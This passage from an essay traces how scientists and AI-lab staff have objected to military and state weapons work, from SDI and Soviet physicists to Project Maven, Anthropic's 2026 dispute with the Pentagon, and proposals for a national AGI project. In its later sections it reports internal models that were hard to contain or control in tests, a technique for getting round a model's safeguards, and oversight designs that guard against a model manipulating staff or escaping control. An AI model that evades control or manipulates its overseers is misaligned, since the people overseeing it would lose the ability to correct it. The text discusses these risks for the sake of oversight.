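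By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by September 1985. In October 1986, organizers counted nearly 7,000 signers, including almost 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*.

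The pledge did not create a shortage of researchers. Academic scientists had submitted close to 2,000 applications for SDI money by August 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*. An official in the office that funded SDI research said he was not bothered by "two or three universities that don't like what we're doing". Support for a boycott was also weaker than opposition to the weapon. In a random survey of 549 physicists for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of SDI, 62 percent opposed deploying the system and 23 percent favored it, but 77 percent supported basic laboratory research on it.

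The pledge's organizers hoped to slow SDI long enough for Congress to reconsider it. Congress cut the 1987 request by almost $2 billion, but SDI's appropriation still rose to $3.53 billion, from $1.62 billion in 1985. The pledge may have made cuts easier to defend, though the budget deficit and doubts within Congress would have produced some anyway. There is clearer evidence for a smaller success. The SDI office changed its wording after the presidents of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology objected to the use of their institutions' names for a research group that only a few of their faculty had joined.

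In a milder letter, *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), current and former scientists at government and industrial laboratories expressed "serious concerns" and asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 2,000 people had signed by October. Most laboratory staff could not choose who funded their work, so for some a pledge would have meant promising to resign. The professors had more freedom to refuse, but the Pentagon could still pressure them. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told the Senate that he was "not particularly interested" in funding researchers who spoke out against the department's aims.

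### Kapitsa and Sakharov

Soviet weapons scientists worked directly for the state, and leaving could be dangerous. In 1945 Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, in charge of the atomic bomb project. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of its governing committee, wrote to Stalin that autumn to complain that Beria treated scientists without respect and was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa also thought the project relied too heavily on copying the Americans, and he asked to leave.

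Stalin let Kapitsa leave the bomb project in December. The following year Kapitsa lost the directorship of his own institute, and he did much of his research at his country house until after Stalin's death. Beria kept control of the project, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. Kapitsa had objected to how Beria ran the work, much as Bacher and Rabi had objected to Groves's plan for Los Alamos, but they had been able to return to good jobs with their reputations intact.

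Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had turned down weapons work before the authorities assigned him to it in 1948. He later recalled that nobody had asked whether he wanted to take part, but that his energy and total absorption in the work came from himself. For years he believed that the Soviet Union needed a bomb to balance the American one.

Sakharov began to object from inside the weapons program. In 1961 he told Nikita Khrushchev that resuming nuclear tests would damage the test ban talks, and Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work and helped build the largest bomb ever tested. In 1962 he tried and failed to stop a test that he thought needlessly duplicated another. That year he also suggested to his minister that the government revive the idea of a ban that exempted underground tests,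 and the treaty of 1963 took that form. Sakharov thought he had helped, but the idea was originally American and Khrushchev had his own reasons to want an agreement.

In 1967 Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in favor of a moratorium on missile defenses and asked for permission to publish his views, which they refused. The next year he circulated an essay on nuclear war, peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom, and after it appeared abroad the authorities barred him from weapons work. He could still do basic physics in Moscow until they exiled him to the closed city of Gorky in 1980. His standing as a bomb designer had protected him while he objected privately, but he lost access to the officials he had been trying to persuade once he spoke in public.

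### Technical claims and policy

Technical objections did get scientists a better hearing. Woodruff could spend two hours with Nitze because he was explaining a laser, and Parnas stressed that his reasons were not political. A scientist who raised a question that a leader regarded as his own could expect a rebuke like Khrushchev's. But a better hearing seldom changed the decision. Officials could answer one expert with another, as Herrington did when he chose Teller over Woodruff. Objections about software were especially easy to answer this way. Slayton, in *Speaking as scientists*, contrasts physicists, who could describe missile defense using simple systems and physical laws, with computer professionals, who had to argue about complex systems and how people build them.

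Policy objections sometimes succeeded. The best example on both sides of the Cold War is the test ban, which scientists argued for to leaders who were already interested. Garwin's evidence against the airliner was mostly technical and economic, but it mattered because Congress was about to vote on its funding. In all these cases, someone with the power to decide had a use for the objection, and that seems to have mattered more than whether its subject was technical.

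Each group faced a different problem in speaking out. Laboratory staff knew the most, but their managers controlled what they could put in writing, and much of the evidence was secret. When reporters asked Woodruff which information was wrong, he said they would never know, because it was legitimately classified. Advisers could see secrets and resign without losing their careers, but the government could replace them or, as Nixon did, abolish the committee. Professors could speak freely and in large numbers, but SDI's supporters dismissed them as uninformed because so much of the research was classified. Parnas came closest to overcoming this, because he had held clearances and served on the panel, and his argument depended on general facts about software that he could publish in full.

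## AI company staff and military work, 2018 to 2026

Managers at a technology company decide which customers to take, so its employees have less choice than professors who disliked the Strategic Defense Initiative and could choose not to apply for its money. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon develop AI to analyze drone footage under a program called Project Maven (Gray, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, 2018). Many Google employees objected.

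### Project Maven

By early April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dozens of them were senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). In the letter, which Software Ethics Casebook reproduces, the signers wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked Pichai to cancel Project Maven and adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The number of signers later passed 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned in May, according to Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*.

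Google's managers at first defended the contract. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, tried to reassure staff at a companywide meeting, and the company called its part of the work "non-offensive". A spokesman said that most of the signatures came before Google could explain the project, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

In June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. According to Gizmodo, the reason she gave was that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Pichai then published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

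The protest acted as a staff check on Google because employees learned of the contract before its renewal, Google would have struggled to replace many skilled engineers at once, and Pichai could end the work. Greene's reported remark is better evidence of the protest's effect than exists for most wartime protests, though she may also have been referring to outside critics. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data analysis software company Palantir.

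Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in 2018, so roughly 5 percent of them signed the letter. Because signers select themselves, the number doesn't show what everyone else thought. But even a minority could make Google's managers worry about losing engineers. The signers were also much freer than Szilard's petitioners. They could organize on the company's network, and reporters could print their letter within weeks.

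The policy Google's staff won lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Its managers had written the principles and could change them without asking the staff. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini.

### What AI researchers told surveys

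After the Maven protest, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but they were less opposed to work on other military uses of AI, especially logistics. They also had little trust in national militaries to manage AI in the public interest.

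*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of 160 AI professionals at American companies. Most felt positive or neutral about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department.

These results are compatible. The conference authors, who included academics and people from many countries, judged specific uses, while the American professionals judged a source of money that could pay for anything from translation software to targeting. A militarized AGI project would fall somewhere between the two questions, since its staff might not know when they joined how the model would be used. Both surveys predate the frontier labs' large defense contracts, so they are a poor guide to what those labs' staff think now.

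### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They formed a new unit, which the Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* describes as a way to bring in senior executives as part-time advisers. The four were Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta; Kevin Weil, the chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, then an adviser to the startup Thinking Machines Lab.

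The Army required the tech executives it commissioned as senior officers to take a short officer course and a fitness test, but had not yet identified their projects, according to Defense One's *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps'* (2025). The executives kept their company jobs. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army would try to prevent conflicts of interest, but *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the new officers would not recuse themselves from their employers' dealings with the Defense Department.

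An executive who advises generals on which technology the Army needs may profit when the Army buys it, even without recommending a particular product. The executive's rank may also give the advice extra weight. In June 2026 the Army commissioned three more executives, which brought the unit to seven. Weil had left OpenAI by then. The Next Web noted that members' companies held billions of dollars in defense contracts. The US Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* credits the first group with influencing important initiatives.

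Detachment 201 gave part-time commissions to people who mostly manage scientists and left them in charge of their civilian staff, whereas Groves's 1943 plan called for full-time commissions at Los Alamos. Bosworth's commission gives the Army no authority over Meta's engineers. The new officers may even influence the Army, because they can advise senior commanders directly.

That access could help staff who object to a military project, if their executive passes the objection on. But an engineer at Meta or Palantir might hesitate to raise an objection with a boss who is an Army officer. There is no public evidence of either effect so far.

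### Anthropic's refusal

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits through software or see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The limits caused no trouble for a long time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

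That fall the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each. He made a technical argument about lethal autonomous warfare, saying that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic knew the product better than the Pentagon did. He made a policy argument about surveillance, saying that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

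The Pentagon's best argument was that elected officials, not a supplier, should set the limits on what the armed forces may do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and called his concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also warned in writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president,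 Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger the military's systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

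Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

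### Two courts and two laws

On March 9 Anthropic sued in California and in Washington. It filed in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
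| Law behind the label | Section 3252, a procurement law that applies to national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person, whatever the motive |
| Reason for the government's action | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
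| Result | Label unlawful; injunction against the measures | Label upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. By then the government had mostly abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties on a critic.

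The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that Anthropic can shape Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon would need new versions. This reasoning did not depend on Anthropic having secret access to deployed models. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government disliked.

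On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

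In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defense work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In May, Anthropic could still continue its contracts with agencies outside the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. In June, a separate export-control order forced the company to withdraw two models for several weeks.

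Both rulings matter for technical staff. Suppose engineers train a model to decline some targeting requests because it keeps misidentifying vehicles, and they tell the Pentagon. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Pentagon could probably treat that training as a supply chain risk. Lin's ruling protects speech better, but she also discussed a rule that lets the government restrict the speech of its employees, and sometimes its contractors, more than the public's. She held that the rule did not apply to penalties as broad as those imposed on Anthropic, and that Anthropic would win even if it did. An engineer fired from a militarized AGI project for publicly criticizing it would probably have to overcome that rule.

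### The company and its staff

Anthropic's management decided to refuse. In the court's account of the negotiations, Amodei and the head of policy, Sarah Heck, represented the company, and no engineer refused a task or threatened to leave. Amodei may have expected his staff to object if he gave in, but that is a guess.

The refusal still shows how much protection a contractor's managers can give the people below them. Anthropic knew what the Pentagon wanted and could argue with the Secretary of Defense in person. It also had some leverage, since he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". These advantages were not enough, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", according to a leaked memorandum in the court record. Anthropic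 kept its limits, which the Pentagon never accepted, and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

Staff at other AI companies tried to stop their employers from taking Anthropic's place. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist military pressure to loosen their restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. If every lab kept the same limits, the Pentagon could not avoid them by switching labs.

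The letter did not prevent OpenAI's agreement. In early March, OpenAI added language against domestic surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over the deal that month and publicly explained why. The staff knew about the agreement and could reach Altman, so they may have helped to change its wording. But many customers and outside critics also complained, and their influence is hard to separate from the staff's.

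Staff of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities, although their employers competed with it. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief warning that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood the technology. Judge Lin cited their brief when she found that the measures would discourage people from speaking. This is a modest example of staff reaching someone with the power to act, because she had other evidence of the same harm and the government did not dispute that point.

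### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number passed 1,200 the next day, and Willison (2026) put it at 1,324 in early August.

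This group was larger than the one that signed "We Will Not Be Divided", but it had support from management. Amodei signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also issued a statement supporting the aim, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI therefore took little risk by signing, so the total is weak evidence of how many would oppose an employer. Some may also have signed because their managers had.

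The signers clearly knew their subject and addressed a government that could act, but their leverage is harder to see. They did not threaten to stop work, and they asked the government to prepare for a slowdown rather than order one. The letter is difficult to assess as a check by staff because no particular decision depended on the government's answer. It might matter more later if the government built tools for verifying a pause, because staff who wanted one would no longer have to answer the objection that nobody could verify it.

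### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that all three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

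Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff tell outsiders, even outsiders it has invited to examine its models, and a researcher who breaks those rules may still be raising a real problem. The public statements don't include what the three told METR, so it is unclear from them whether OpenAI would have treated the same breach differently if the subject had been less awkward.

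The three knew enough to act as a staff check on OpenAI, and METR gave them a way to reach people outside the company. METR could publish criticism but could not order OpenAI to change anything. The three had little leverage because OpenAI decided it could do without them, and there is no clear evidence that they changed any of its decisions.

The effect on their former colleagues may be larger. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That is plausible even if OpenAI's account is correct, because a researcher who doesn't know exactly where the limit is may avoid the whole subject. But the three could name themselves and dispute the company's account in the press. OpenAI also can't withhold a clearance to keep them out of jobs elsewhere, as the government did to Condon.

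### Fears about unreleased models

In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

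The report says "many" without giving a number, and people who talk to reporters about their employer are as self-selected as people who sign letters. Still, these employees had direct knowledge of models that outsiders could not examine, and they disagreed about the remedy, so the report is unlikely to reflect a single organized campaign.

OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A delay would not necessarily show that staff had caused it, because staff and management may have reached the same view from the same test results.

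Anyone who described these models to Axios without permission risked being fired and possibly sued. If a militarized AGI project had classified the models, describing them to a reporter could have been a crime.

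## The staff of a national AGI project in published proposals and in law, 2024 to 2026

An engineer's risk of going to prison for describing a dangerous model to a reporter would depend partly on whom the engineer had built it for. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification applies to information that the government owns or controls, or that others produce for it. The order normally doesn't cover a frontier lab's own research, but similar research under a defense contract can be classified. Published plans for a national AGI project differ in how close they would bring lab staff to the government and in what the staff could do about a decision they opposed.

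### Four plans for the workforce

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with cloud computing companies and the government. The venture might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Most researchers would then remain company employees, though he thought the military might employ them directly.

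Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face "extreme vetting" and constant monitoring, and accept "reduced freedom to leave". He doesn't explain whether he means leaving the site or leaving the job. A company can stop its staff from taking a laptop home, but it can't ordinarily stop them from quitting. Preventing that would probably require military commissions, a draft or a new law.

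Aschenbrenner relies on the restraints that already apply to the armed forces, such as the courts, the Constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He proposes no way for the researchers themselves to object, which is surprising given his history. According to Harris and Harris in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security.

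Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists for their plan. They concluded that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. Most of the energy and security experts they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such work day to day. The labs would therefore build the system in a public-private partnership, under the department's supervision. The Department of Energy is civilian, but the Harrises also want offensive operations against rival projects from the start, which would give military and intelligence officers a large role.

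Under the proposal by Harris and Harris, investigators would check where employees have traveled and where their relatives live. The project would monitor communications continuously, and staff might have to hand over personal phones and laptops for review. An executive order would let labs dismiss people on the basis of background checks without wrongful termination suits. One senior researcher said that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad, so strict vetting could exclude many of the people best able to do the work. Harris and Harris mention "executive authorities and other tools" for dealing with researchers who fail the checks, but they redact the details.

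They also call for whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems. Oversight officials would talk directly to researchers, because some labs filter what they tell the government. The surveillance could undermine these measures, because a researcher whose employer reads private messages and can fire people over a background check may not believe a promise of protection.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the government has taken direct control of AGI development and asks how to make it safer. She takes no position on whether a national project is likely or wise. The staff could include government employees and contractors, and both would have the same formal channel for dissent.

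Under a looser model called soft nationalization, the government gains control over the existing labs one measure at a time. It might put representatives on their boards or require its approval for large training runs. It could also require clearances for key researchers, limit their foreign travel and bar them from later working for organizations tied to a rival country. Making them government employees or conscripting them into jobs would be an extreme step. Soft nationalization may be more likely than a single project because the government could get most of the control it wants without buying some of the world's largest companies.

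| Plan | Likely employer | Chain of command | Vetting and secrecy | Objecting or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Companies in a joint venture | National security officials, some confirmed by the Senate | Extreme vetting, constant monitoring, secure rooms | No channel for objections; "reduced freedom to leave" |
| Harris and Harris | Labs in a public-private partnership | Probably the Energy Department, at a high level | Checks on family and travel; monitored communications; closely held decisions | Whistleblower protection and a duty to report |
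| Hastings-Woodhouse | The government or its contractors | Project leaders and a civilian-led board | Data centers cut off from outside networks; regular exchange among safety teams | Anonymous dissent and power to pause training |
| Soft nationalization | The existing companies, at least at first | Company managers under growing government direction | Clearances and classified research | Limits on travel and later jobs; conscription at the extreme |

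Soft nationalization would give the staff less bargaining power than the physicists had in January 1943. Bacher and Rabi could refuse to join Los Alamos unless it stayed civilian. An engineer whose employer slowly became part of a militarized AGI project might never have a distinct moment to decide whether to join.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, call this model a strategic mistake in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

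Chessen and Martell argue that the Manhattan Project was meant to produce a bomb, whereas AGI would be useful in many fields. The country that applied it most widely would benefit most, and secrecy would hinder that. They also think that a secret, military-led effort would make the public distrust AI, just as the association with weapons made people distrust nuclear power. It might even favor China, which is good at building power plants and other infrastructure quickly.

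They prefer the Apollo program, which was public and led by civilians. Like the Manhattan Project, it cost roughly 0.4 percent of the economy a year. An Apollo-style program would pay for civilian uses of AI, safety research, education and energy production.

Apollo's workforce was not purely civilian. An Air Force general, Samuel Phillips, directed the program from 1964 to 1969. The program was open, but its managers did not always welcome bad news. Thomas Baron, an inspector for the contractor North American Aviation, compiled a long report on safety problems at the launch site. The company dismissed him in January 1967, weeks before a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad. Baron could still testify publicly before a House subcommittee that April, which an inspector on the Manhattan Project could not have done.

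The main reply to Chessen and Martell is that the threat of theft would force any national project into secrecy. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes a government project necessary. Current and former lab researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Guarding the computers would not prevent that conversation, so the project would have to limit who talked to whom, as Groves did.

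Chessen and Martell accept that expensive models will need protection from theft, but they expect attempts to keep AGI knowledge secret to fail because so much has already spread. If they are right, the staff would bear the burdens of compartmentalization for little benefit. Even if they are wrong, the case for secrecy is much stronger for training methods than for safety problems, because an engineer can usually tell a reviewer that a test was not done without explaining how to build the model.

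### The government's powers in 2026

By the end of 2026 the government had begun to control who could use the labs' models, but it had not merged the labs. In June President Trump issued an executive order that provided for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the President could not lawfully have imposed licensing without relying on a statute, and the order relied on none.

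The government used export controls instead. On June 12, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Export controls can apply inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

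Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, though the letter gave no details. In the cases the company had seen, people using the technique had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected publicly. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

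The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI had confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

These actions did not create a militarized AGI project, since the Commerce Department is civilian and the labs' managers still answered to their own boards. But the June directive cut off foreign employees because of their nationality, with no finding about any individual, and took effect before anyone at the company could contest it. A national project could use the same power to remove a large part of its technical staff in an evening, though it would also lose their work.

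The review framework has become secret too. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which describes the framework as voluntary in name only. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing to enforce a request for information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). Engineers may therefore be building models under release rules they can't read.

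The Pentagon threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Act might also let the President direct so much computing power to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model, although the law's reach is contested. Staff could still resign, but no other employer would have the computers for comparable work, whereas the physicists who turned down Los Alamos could go on building radar.

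### A board that could stop training

Of the four plans, Hastings-Woodhouse's would give the staff the most power. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run halted at once by a designated colleague. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would have no contact with the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it in writing to the project's compliance and risk teams. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

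Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. She also cites *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), in which the Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that he reasonably feared could kill or seriously injure him. The right she proposes is broader, because it would stop the whole training run rather than excuse one person from one task. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse it, but thinks the need for senior approval would limit the damage.

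Civilian experts would lead the board, and Congress would give it binding authority. It would decide whether the project could train a model at a new scale, and whether staff could use the finished model in their own research. At each checkpoint, technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. A supermajority would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so she expects these rules to cause pauses.

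A legal power to stop training would change the source of the staff's leverage. Kistiakowsky could put pressure on Groves because Groves could not easily replace him. A junior engineer with this power would have leverage even if a hundred others could do the same job, at least until the board met.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes the Interim Committee of 1945 as a precedent for civilian oversight, but its scientific panel as a warning because it could only advise. She would make experts full members with binding votes. Votes for the panel would not have helped the scientists in Chicago who wanted a demonstration of the bomb, because the panel rejected one. Experts on a board can disagree with the staff, so the staff would also need a way to put their own case to the board.

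Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic uses to other officials, partly to avoid concentrating too much power in one body. The board would therefore not have ruled on the Franck Report. She admits that technical safety and strategic use can be hard to separate. An engineer who thought a model might escape human control could go to the board, but one who objected to using a reliable model for mass surveillance would probably have to go elsewhere.

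She also considers where to find independent members. She remarks in passing that many or most lab employees "may have been drafted into the project itself", by which she means that outside experts would be scarce; she does not propose conscription. She suggests recruiting from outside research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and from government testing bodies. A large enough project could absorb most of the experts who were supposed to inspect it, leaving those outside groups among the few places with people able to judge its work.

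Her best model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees nuclear weapons sites. The President nominates up to five experts and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one party. That board can only make recommendations, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has binding powers, is a closer match. President Trump dismissed one of the Commission's members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, which shows a weakness in the plan. A president who could remove members of an AGI board at will could assemble a majority in favor of the next training run.

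### Clearances and the courts

Without such a board, an engineer who objected would depend on existing law, which protects a job much better than it protects a security clearance. In the leading case, the Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at its submarine facility in Washington State, because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem, then removed him because his job required one.

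Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it had been right to deny the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance".

The ruling weakens the civil servant's main protection. A director who wanted to fire a troublesome scientist for poor work would need a good reason and would have to defend it on appeal. If security officials withdrew the scientist's clearance instead, the appeal could not examine their judgment.

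Contractors' employees have somewhat better procedures because of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who lost his clearance and his job in 1953 on evidence from people he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) because neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorized such a process. President Eisenhower then issued an order under which contractors' employees usually get written reasons and can ask for a hearing. They may be out of work until the hearing takes place, and they can still lose.

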